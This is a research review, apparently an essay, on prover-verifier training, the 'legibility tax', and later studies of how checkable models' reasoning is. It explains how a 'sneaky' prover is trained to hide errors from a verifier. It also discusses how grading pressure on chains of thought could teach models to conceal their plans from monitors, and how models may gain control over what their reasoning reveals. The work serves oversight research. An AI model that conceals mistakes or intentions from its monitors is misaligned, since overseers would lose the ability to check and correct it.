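By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the initial prover's, but the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the correctness-only prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They plot the accuracies but don't print the numbers, so the figures here come from elsewhere. OpenAI reports that the method achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee give 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover, which would mean the helpful prover got twice as many problems wrong. The two accounts agree if the initial prover solved about 40% of the problems, because 60 is halfway between 40 and 80.

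### A tax on performance

The word "tax" comes from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Leike, who later co-authored the study with Kirchner, uses "alignment tax" for any extra cost of aligning an AI system. A performance tax is the aligned model's worse performance at some task than an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before its release. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to legibility, which the post doesn't discuss.

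The legibility tax is a performance tax, but prover-verifier training also imposes the other two kinds of tax. Each round restarts from the initial prover, so producing the round 5 prover took six phases of reinforcement learning and six verifiers, compared with one phase and no verifier for the correctness-only prover.

Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computation a model needs at answering time to make up for what it lost. If a model must always write two solutions and keep the better one to match the baseline, the tax is 100%. Kim and Lee's figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that the helpful prover's second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first and that its verifier never makes a mistake. The prover could then write a second solution whenever the verifier rejected the first, which would raise its accuracy from 60% to 84% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) for about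 40% more computation. The real tax would be higher, since a prover that fails a problem once will often fail it again and verifiers do make mistakes. But the correctness-only prover also uses extra computation, because it solves each question in several ways.

Leike worries that methods with a high performance tax won't be used. In a competitive market, he writes, even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a rival's less aligned model. He expects the tax to matter much less for AI systems that do alignment research, since they have no customers to lose, and he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable there in some circumstances. By that reasoning, a company might reject the legibility tax on a commercial product but accept it on a research system whose work its own staff have to check.

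### Why the helpful prover is less accurate

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have limited the prover's accuracy by having a small verifier score the only text in which the prover can work out the problem. The correctness-only prover was free to try several methods there, but the helpful prover might lower its reward by including untidy working, even if that working helped it find the answer.

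Sharing a network with the sneaky prover is another likely cause of the lost accuracy. It may contribute to the helpful prover's drop late in each round. The helpful role also gets only about half of the solutions written in training, while every solution in the correctness-only run trains the model to be correct.

The SRC reward could add to the loss in accuracy, because a correct solution that scores below its batch's average earns the same −1 as a wrong one. For example, a prover might write plain solutions that are right 60% of the time and sprawling ones, which try several methods, that are right 80% of the time. If the verifier gives every plain solution 0.1 and every sprawling one −0.1, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 0, so even the correct sprawling solutions earn −1.

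| Style | Right | Verifier's score | Average SRC reward | Average CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Sprawling | 80% | −0.1 | −1 | −0.48 |

SRC strongly favors the plain, less accurate style because of a trivial difference in score. CGC, with its penalty of −2 for wrong answers, favors the more accurate style, but it would also favor the plain one if the difference in score were larger. It is hard to tell from the experiments how much SRC reduced accuracy, because the CGC runs had problems of their own.

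One result suggests that neither the shared network nor SRC is the main cause of the loss in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues kept both when they used a verifier as large as the prover, and they got accurate provers whose solutions were hard to check. If either were enough to cause a large loss, those provers should have suffered it too. The loss appears when the verifier is weak enough to need a legible solution, which fits the explanation that the same text has to serve as both reasoning and proof. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kirchner and colleagues describe the provers' performance only as strong and do not say how it compared with the correctness-only prover's.

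The size of the legibility tax also depends on when each prover's training stopped. The correctness-only prover's accuracy dropped sharply at 8,000 steps, when its solutions reached the maximum length. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped it earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, but say they know of no principled way to choose that point. If an early checkpoint solved 60% of the problems and was as easy to check as the final helpful prover, stopping early would have given the same legibility for the same loss of accuracy, and the verifiers and extra rounds would have gained nothing. But the human test used the helpful prover from the end of each round, after its late drop in accuracy, so a slightly earlier checkpoint might have shown a smaller tax. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against legibility for many checkpoints of both provers.

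### A solver and a translator

If the trouble is that one text has two jobs, the obvious remedy is to write two texts. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model to get as many answers right as possible, then training a second to turn its working into a proof that a reader can check. They did not try this. Kim and Lee, of KAIST in South Korea, did so in 2026 and call the method a decoupled prover-verifier game. It runs as follows:

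1. Train a solver by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then freeze it.
2. Have the solver write 16 solutions to each training problem.
3. Train a verifier to tell correct translations from incorrect ones, using translations from this round and all earlier ones.
4. Freeze the verifier and train a translator against it in two roles. The faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution and has to keep the solver's answer. The sneaky translator also sees the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.
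5. Go back to step 3 with fresh copies of the base verifier and translator, for eight rounds in all.

The translator, in its two roles, replaces the original game's prover, and most of the procedure is the same. One difference is that Kim and Lee double the weight of each successive round in the verifier's training data, instead of giving the earlier rounds equal shares, so the newest translations always make up more than half of the data.

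Splitting the work in this way required new definitions. Kim and Lee point out that a model can realistically be wrong about some problems and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right. Let s(x) be the solver's solution to problem x and τ(s(x)) the translation of it. As before, c is 1 for a correct final answer and v is the verifier's score. The decoupled game has three requirements:

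- Completeness: if c(x, τ(s(x))) = 1, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1. The verifier accepts every translation that has the right answer.
- Soundness: if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0, for every problem x and every possible solution z.
- Faithfulness: τ(s(x)) has the same final answer as s(x).

All three requirements can be met even when the solver is wrong. In the earlier problem about library books, the correct total is 168, but the solver answered 126 before its training. A faithful translator must write a solution that ends at 126, and a sound verifier must reject it. The reader can tell from the rejection that something is wrong with the answer. In the original game, the same mistake by the helpful prover would violate completeness.

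### The theorem when the solver is wrong

Kim and Lee prove that a verifier and a faithful translator meet the three requirements if and only if they belong, with some sneaky translator, to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The proof follows the one for the original game but must also cover problems that the solver gets wrong. On these problems, both translators argue for a wrong answer, so a sound verifier gives both a score of 0 whatever they write. The faithful translator could raise its score only by switching to the right answer, but it would then be unfaithful and earn less. The sneaky translator can't do better either, and the verifier's loss is zero because it scores wrong solutions correctly. A translator that is unfaithful on some problem can earn more by matching the solver's answer, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

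As in the original theorem, the soundness argument needs a verifier that can reach zero loss. A weak verifier can do this more easily here, because it needs a recognisable correct solution only for the problems that the solver gets right and can reject every solution to the others.

The theorem's reward gives the faithful translator more for a more convincing translation even if the solver's answer is wrong, so the translator would learn to defend the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee's actual reward therefore changes sign when the solver is wrong. They normalise the verifier's scores for the four translations in a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A translation gets −2 if it breaks its role or scores at or below the average. A faithful translation that scores above the average gets its normalised score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the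 solver was wrong.

Suppose the four scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and all four translations keep the solver's answer. The standard deviation is about 2.24.

| Verifier's score | Normalised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The change of sign weakens the incentive to defend wrong answers but doesn't reverse it. When the solver is wrong, the most convincing translation now earns less than the second most convincing one, though both still earn more than the two unconvincing translations. Convincing translations earn more in any batch of four, because a normalised score in a batch that small can't exceed about 1.73, so the penalty for being convincing is always smaller than the penalty of 2 for being unconvincing. A smaller flat penalty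 for unconvincing translations, or none at all when the solver is wrong, would do more to discourage the faithful translator from writing persuasive arguments for false answers.

### How much the accuracy figures show

Kim and Lee tested all their models on 1,024 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of the GSM8K set:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 2 7B) | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
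| Solver followed by the trained translator | 56.9% |
| Their reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, since a difference of 0.1 points on 1,024 problems is a single problem. But a loss was unlikely, because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and the reward penalises any other answer. On test problems, its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. A model that copied the answer and wrote nonsense above it would have preserved accuracy just as well, so the 56.9% accuracy shows that the translator follows instructions, not that its solutions are easy to check.

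The evidence for checkability is much thinner. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became more robust. Kim and Lee also observe that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. In their library books example, the round 0 translation takes five numbered steps, two of which only restate the question. The round 8 version has two steps and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the final addition of 42 and 126, so a reader has to do that sum to check it. A reader looking for a missed step might prefer the version that wrote everything out.

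Kim and Lee acknowledge that they ran no tests with human checkers. The original method is of interest mainly because it transferred from model verifiers to people, and a translator trained on small open models might not show that transfer. Their verifier was also much closer in size to the model it checked. Their verifier, Qwen2 1.5B, has about a fifth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, while the verifier in the main run by Kirchner and colleagues had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier with half a billion parameters and found limited improvement in legibility.

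The comparison with the original game may also exaggerate the advantage of a separate translator. In the reproduction, the helpful prover kept only about a quarter of the accuracy that the solver gained (12.7 points out of 47.4), compared with the half that OpenAI reports for the original. Something in the reproduction made the tax worse, and Kim and Lee list several changes that could be responsible:

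- They divided the verifier's scores by their standard deviation in the prover's reward. This magnifies small differences, so when a verifier barely distinguishes between a batch's solutions, the prover still gets large rewards for beating the average by a hair.
- They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Having to work it out, as in the original, might have given the shared network some extra practice at solving problems.
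- They used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, different prompts and much smaller models, and trained the verifier with a cross-entropy loss.

Kim and Lee made the first two changes because training was too slow without them. The two methods also had unequal resources. The reproduction stopped in round 4, while the decoupled game ran for eight rounds. For reinforcement learning, Kim and Lee trained only a very small set of added parameters, using low-rank adaptation at rank 1, the lowest possible. The decoupled game had one such set for solving problems and another for translating, but in the original game a single set had to make the prover better at mathematics, more convincing, and able to deceive on request.

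Kim and Lee name another possible cause of the loss in accuracy. Their reproduction, like the original, gave the prover no room to reason before it wrote its proof. A prover that first worked out the problem in private and then wrote a separate solution for the verifier might avoid most of the loss without a translator. Testing this would show whether the loss comes from the lack of private reasoning or from rewarding correctness and checkability together, which the present experiments can't separate. Kim and Lee leave the test for future work.

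The separate translator also replaces part of the loss in accuracy with extra computation. A second model has to read the solver's solution and write another, so each answer takes perhaps twice the computation if the models are the same size and the texts are about the same length. In Leike's terms, that is a performance tax of roughly 100%. Users could reduce it by requesting translations only for answers they intend to check. If one answer in ten were translated, the extra computation would be about 10%.

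### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Accuracy is one reason to use a separate proof. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that any training pressure on a model's chain of thought might make the model more likely to hide its intentions. Developers now read models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If the reward depends on how that reasoning looks to a grader, a model that plans to cheat can increase its reward either by cheating less or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. Training can't easily reward only the first change, because the plan disappears from the reasoning in both cases.

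The original game applies this kind of pressure because the verifier scores everything the prover writes. The sneaky role also rewards text that hides a mistake from its reader, and the same network plays the helpful role. This is harmless on grade-school arithmetic, and the sneaky prompt openly asks for the deception. It is not known whether a capable model that has practised concealment on request would be more inclined to conceal things unprompted, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about running the game on a model's private reasoning.

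OpenAI's stated practice has since moved away from grading a model's reasoning. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and offered some initial guidelines. One of them, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. A verifier that scores the whole chain of thought, as in the original game, would violate this guideline. The decoupled game is compatible with it, because a program grades only the solver's final answer, and the verifier's scores train a different model after the solver's weights are frozen.

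A single model that reasons in private and then writes a proof would fall between them. The verifier would see only the proof, which satisfies the rule as stated. But the same weights produce both texts, so training that changes how the model writes its proofs could also change how it writes its reasoning. A separate translator avoids this risk but requires extra computation.

The rule against grading chains of thought has proved difficult to follow. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, model graders had access to the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. This is some reassurance about brief or light grading,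 but prover-verifier training would deliberately apply grading pressure to every solution over several rounds.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning: how much the model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased how much models could do without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over its contents. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. If so, developers will have more need for proofs that can be checked without trusting the reasoning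 behind them.

A proof of that kind can't replace monitoring, because faithfulness in the decoupled game applies only to the final answer. In the problem about Shawna's father, the solver swaps the two relations and makes Shawna 15 instead of 9, but still reaches the correct 45. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. A translator could write 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, and the verifier should score this higher than the swapped version. The reader would rightly accept the answer without learning that the solver had misread the question.

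## Measurements of models not trained to be checkable

The correctness-only prover was a single model trained on grade-school problems. Four studies published between October 2025 and April 2026 help show whether newer models have the same problem on harder tasks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and no developer has reported training them against a verifier. The most accurate models often do badly when a weaker reader has to use or check their work, but it is much less clear that training for correct answers is the cause.

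### How much of a solution a weaker model needs

Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. They collected reasoning traces from 12 open models on 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They cut each trace off after every third sentence and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), continue from each cut and give an answer.

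Transfer utility is the weak models' accuracy averaged over all the lengths at which a trace is cut, from its first 2% to the whole trace, counting only traces that reached the right answer. A trace scores about 0.2 if a weak model succeeds only once it has 80% of the trace, and about 0.7 if it succeeds from 30% on. A trace that skips steps gives the weak model less to build on, so it should score lower.

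A trace that opened with the answer would score very well, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second-order measure. It is high when the points where the weak model first succeeds are spread evenly along the traces.

The table shows eight of the 12 models. The accuracy is an average over the three sets. The last column is the share of each model's MATH errors that Phi caught in a separate test.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank on accuracy | Rank on transfer utility | Average trace on MATH (tokens) | MATH errors caught |
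|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 581 | 34.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 748 | 52.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 2,164 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 3,456 | 81.0% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 684 | 53.0% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 4,471 | Not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 | 1,311 | 84.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 593 | 71.5% |

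Accuracy and transfer utility had a fairly weak negative relation, with a rank correlation of −0.39 across the 36 combinations of model and problem set. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate but came second to last on transfer utility, and two of the four best models on transfer were among the less accurate ones. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was third on accuracy and first on transfer, and the least accurate model was only seventh on transfer.

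Some of that relation may come from the token limit. Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens, and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 on the science questions, of which it solved 29%. It probably ran out of room on some of them. The limit lowers the accuracy of models that write long responses, which are also the models that do best on transfer.

Trace length also matters because the traces are cut by percentage. Half of an average MATH trace is about 2,200 tokens for OpenReasoning-32B and 290 for GPT-OSS-120B, so the weak model gets far more text to work from in the first case. The correlation between length and transfer utility was 0.68. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of the score that length predicts, the new ranking still agreed fairly well with the old one over all three sets (0.73). On MATH alone the agreement was 0.41, which could be chance with only 12 models.

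The researchers also excluded every truncated trace that already contained the answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on the science questions, so part of its original rank came from stating answers early. GPT-OSS-120B fell to last on both, so early answers in other models' traces don't explain its low rank.

### Whether weak models catch the errors

Transfer utility can't show whether a reader would notice a mistake, because it uses only correct traces. Roytburg and colleagues tested that by asking weak models whether a trace was fully correct. The weak models were the two earlier sizes and OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Some of the wrong traces were the stronger models' own failed attempts at problems that most of the 12 got wrong. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

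On MATH, Phi raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for the models' own errors. It also caught more of the errors in those traces, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.71. These figures come from 11 models, because OpenReasoning-32B is missing from the results.

Phi caught 77% of the errors that Gemini inserted into GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 83% of those it inserted into DeepSeek-R1's. When the models made the errors themselves, Phi caught 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 81% of DeepSeek-R1's. So GPT-OSS-120B's short traces aren't especially hard to check when another model inserts the error. Its own errors may be subtler, or they may come from harder problems, since a model that solves 96% of the MATH set fails mostly on the hardest ones.

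The relation weakened on other tasks. On the LSAT puzzles with inserted errors, Phi still raised fewer false alarms on traces with higher transfer utility, but it didn't catch more errors. On the science questions, all three weak models were close to guessing, and no relation remained once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. Their explanation is that a small model can recheck arithmetic from the trace but can't rederive a chemistry fact it hasn't learned. In terms of the prover-verifier game, such a model may have no sound rule available. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, did no better than guessing even on MATH.

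Roytburg and colleagues then looked at reward models, which developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer and then use to train other models. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved, the scores from two general reward models had almost no relation to transfer utility (correlations of −0.08 and −0.09). The scores from a third model, which scores each step of a solution, showed no relation either. Training on these scores would therefore barely reward a model for writing traces that a weaker model can continue. The two general models did tend to give higher scores to traces that did well on the second-order measure, but that measure falls steeply with length, so they may simply be scoring shorter text higher.

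### Judging an answer with and without its justification

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether the justification a model shows users, excluding any hidden reasoning, helps them judge its answer. A rater judges each answer first alone, then with its justification. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater's first verdict was correct. Balanced verifiability is the rater's accuracy with the justification, calculated for each group and averaged over the four.

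Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and 90 are right.

| Answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Number | Correct verdicts with the justification | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The balanced score is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 4 = 0.625, and the rater is correct on 88 of the 100 answers. A rater who accepted everything would be correct on 90 but would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

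Zhu and colleagues applied this to seven models, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks included GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were the raters.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K balanced score | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
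| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

The more accurate models mostly score lower, including on the three benchmarks of factual knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA). Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 are exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest score on MATH500 despite an accuracy of 90%, and Qwen3 has the highest score on TruthfulQA despite being more accurate there than the three weakest models.

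Nearly all of the difference comes from wrong answers. When raters had rejected a wrong GSM8K answer without seeing its justification, they changed their verdict after reading it about three times in four for DeepSeek-V3 and about one time in four for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the change could come from the procedure, since the raters had a short space to think when they judged the answer alone and none when they read the justification. But the procedure was the same for every model, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two.

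The scores of the best models are unreliable for two reasons. A model that is right 98% of the time is wrong on about four questions in 200, and half of its score depends on those few questions. On GSM8K, up to 2% of the questions may also be faulty, and Qwen3 was marked wrong on only 2.2%. Some of its answers that differ from the official ones may therefore be right, in which case the raters who accepted them were right too.

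### The students and the rewritten justifications

To check their model raters against people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a short test of mathematics and English. They chose 40 answers to MATH500 problems at about the level of an American high-school competition, ten from each of the four groups, so half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. A warning appeared after three minutes, and the platform moved on after four. Students who judged more accurately earned more.

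The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers they saw alone and 80.9% of those they saw with a justification. With 152 judgements of each kind, the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The justifications did not measurably help, perhaps because the students had enough time to work on the problems themselves.

The students and the model raters agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) in the settings that Zhu and colleagues then adopted. They call this high, though many researchers would call it moderate. The students did not compare solutions from different models, so the finding that accurate models score lower comes only from the model raters.

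Zhu and colleagues also tried to raise the scores of three smaller models by rewriting their justifications while leaving the answers unchanged. Improving the style didn't reliably help. One rewrite split each solution into numbered steps of one calculation or inference each, and on GSM8K it lowered the balanced score for all three models. The raters caught fewer wrong answers than before, presumably because a tidy layout makes faulty reasoning look more careful. Making unconfident answers sound less certain also helped little, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

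Two methods did raise the score, and both bring in information that the original justification lacked:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** is for mathematics. A model compares the solution with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites it so that the points of disagreement are visible. It raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on GSM8K and MATH500.
- **Oracle-rephrase** is for factual questions. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim, and the rewritten justification carries a note beside every claim that failed the check or that the stronger model couldn't check. It raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086 on MMLU and TruthfulQA.

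These gains are small compared with the variation in the measure. Zhu and colleagues report scores of 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 for the same Tulu model on GSM8K in different parts of the paper. But each method improved the score for all six combinations of model and benchmark it was meant for, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The second method requires a stronger model that can answer the question correctly. Anyone with such a model could use its answer directly, and there may be no stronger model than the most capable ones.

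### Before and after training on right answers

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) studied the same models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Its main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade.

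One of their two measures, causal importance, shows whether the model needed its reasoning to reach its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token, force the model to answer, and record the probability it gives to the answer it eventually reached. If the reasoning has T tokens, pₖ is that probability after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them, then

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

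where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that was already sure of its answer before it began to reason scores close to 0.

The other measure, sufficiency, shows whether the reasoning alone leads to one answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then answers twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

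The measure differs from checkability because a wrong solution can get full marks by misleading the second model, as the problem about Shawna's father shows. The correct solution becomes 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = ?, and the second model should answer 45 with or without the question. The wrong solution becomes 3 × 5 = 15, 5 × 15 = ?. Without the question, the second model will answer 75. With the question, it may notice the mistake and answer 45, which scores 0, or follow the reasoning to 75, which scores 1. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive and treat a low score as more informative than a high one.

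After training, causal importance had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but tended to fall substantially where it rose by less. On a task about manipulating matrices, for example, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

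Yu and colleagues think the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning in words. To test this, they trained the same model to answer directly. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it became about as accurate as the model that wrote out its reasoning, or more so. That model's text had become emptier, which is a different failure from that of the correctness-only prover, whose solutions grew long and muddled.

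The outcome changed when Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a small set of high-quality reasoning. Both measures rose substantially and kept improving during the reinforcement learning that followed. Fine-tuning first may not be enough for every model, though. The correctness-only prover also began with fine-tuning on human-written mathematics, but its solutions still became hard to check late in training.

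They also raised both measures without those examples by adding the measures to the reward, and the model was as accurate as one rewarded only for right answers. That would be an improvement in reasoning with no legibility tax. However, training on a measure tends to raise it, and a higher sufficiency score doesn't mean that a reader would catch a wrong solution.

### Where the measures disagree

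The 0–4 ratings that Emmons and colleagues use show little problem with models' private reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the reasoning of five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, counting only correct answers. It rated legibility and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the answer. GPT-OSS-120B got 99.7% of the maximum for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, and DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% and 98.1%. The two models differed much more on other measures. GPT-OSS-120B came 11th on transfer utility and DeepSeek-R1 third, and Phi caught 35% of one model's errors on MATH and 81% of the other's.

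These ratings measure whether a reader can follow the text, so a text can earn full marks while hiding a false step well. The rater is also a strong model, which can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, whereas a model with 1 billion parameters cannot fill it in.

| Measure | Reader | What earns a high score | Wrong solutions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility rating, 0–4 | Strong model standing in for a person | Text that is easy to follow | No |
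| Transfer utility | Two small models | Early steps that lead to the right answer | No |
| Balanced verifiability | Three mid-sized models | Correct verdicts on right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Strong model | The same answer with and without the question | Yes, without being told apart |
| Timed test by Kirchner and colleagues | People with 45 seconds | Fast, correct verdicts | Yes |

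Longer traces do better on transfer utility but can be too long for a person to check in limited time. The correctness-only prover tended to solve each problem several ways, which might well have raised its transfer utility.

The studies also measure different texts, since balanced verifiability covers what a user sees and the other new measures cover the reasoning before it. GPT-OSS-120B could reason tersely in private, write a clear solution for the user, and still have low transfer utility. In the original experiment, the reasoning and the solution were a single text.

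### What comparing finished models cannot show

DeepSeek-V3 differs from Llama 3.1 8B in size, pretraining data, later training and the questions it gets wrong, and any of these differences could explain why raters accept more of its mistakes. Question difficulty alone might explain it, since a strong model's remaining errors are on questions that the raters probably can't solve either. A correlation across seven or 12 such models can't separate these causes, however many answers each model gives. Roytburg and colleagues warn that their results don't show that raising transfer utility would make a model's reasoning easier to monitor.

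Comparing versions of one model from different stages of its training removes most of these differences. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on four benchmarks after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (training towards the response in each pair that raters preferred), and in their final released form. In their figures, balanced verifiability is 0.05 to 0.13 higher for the final model than for the pretrained model in all eight cases, although they conclude that post-training leaves it flat.

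The gains came mostly from right answers, which the raters recognised more often in every case. In every case, they also became more likely to accept a wrong answer that they had rejected before reading its justification. The share of wrong answers they caught fell most clearly in the preference stage. Before that stage, raters who read the justifications caught 72% of the wrong Tulu answers on GSM8K that they had accepted on the answer alone. Afterwards, they caught 60%. The preference stage rewards responses people like, so this result is evidence about a different kind of training than the correctness-only prover received.

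The experiment by Yu and colleagues is closer to the original problem because it isolates the effect of rewarding right answers, but it used small models and didn't test whether readers could catch their errors. A direct test would train copies of one capable model with and without a verifier, then give both sets of solutions to the same readers. Kirchner and colleagues did that on grade-school arithmetic, and none of these four studies repeated it on harder problems.

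## Tests on harder mathematics, code, search and science questions

Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover on one set of fairly easy arithmetic problems, each with a known answer. They expect the method to work in any subject where a finite set of final answers can serve as labels, and they suggest trying it on harder mathematics, coding and data on people's preferences. They did not test whether a prover trained on arithmetic also writes more checkable solutions in other subjects. They also expect the method to fail where people can't put their reasons into words. For example, most people can recognise a familiar face but couldn't write down how they do it, so there would be no solution to check.

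As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on a harder subject, by training a prover against a weaker learned verifier and then having people check the prover's solutions. Later work has covered only parts of it.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

The verifier in the original game reads one message and decides, which in theory confines it to NP, the problems whose proofs are quick to check. Hammond and Adam-Day compare several arrangements that go further:

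| Arrangement | Provers | Messages | Problems it can handle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | One | NP |
| Questions and answers | 1 | Several | PSPACE |
| Debate | 2, on opposite sides | Several | PSPACE |
| Cross-examination | 2, on the same side | Several | NEXP |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. NEXP also includes problems whose proofs may be far too long for the verifier to read. Cross-examination depends on keeping the two provers apart, so that the verifier can catch contradictions between their answers.

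These results assume provers with unlimited computing power and a verifier that makes no mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the guarantees are weaker when the provers and verifier are neural networks, so they also ran experiments.

In the smaller test, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten linked points were the same apart from their labels. A verifier that can ask questions can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Both networks were trained by reinforcement learning, and verifiers that could question a single prover learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The other three arrangements brought no gain. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, because a verifier limited to one incoming message can't ask such questions, and a verifier facing two provers finds it harder to learn. The prover's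 help mattered most to verifiers too weak to solve the problem alone, which is the case prover-verifier training is meant for.

Some of their protocols are also zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier becomes convinced of the answer but learns nothing else. A developer might want this to stop others from copying a model through its answers. With a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the verifier could check that an answer is right without learning anything about why.

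### Finding planted bugs in code

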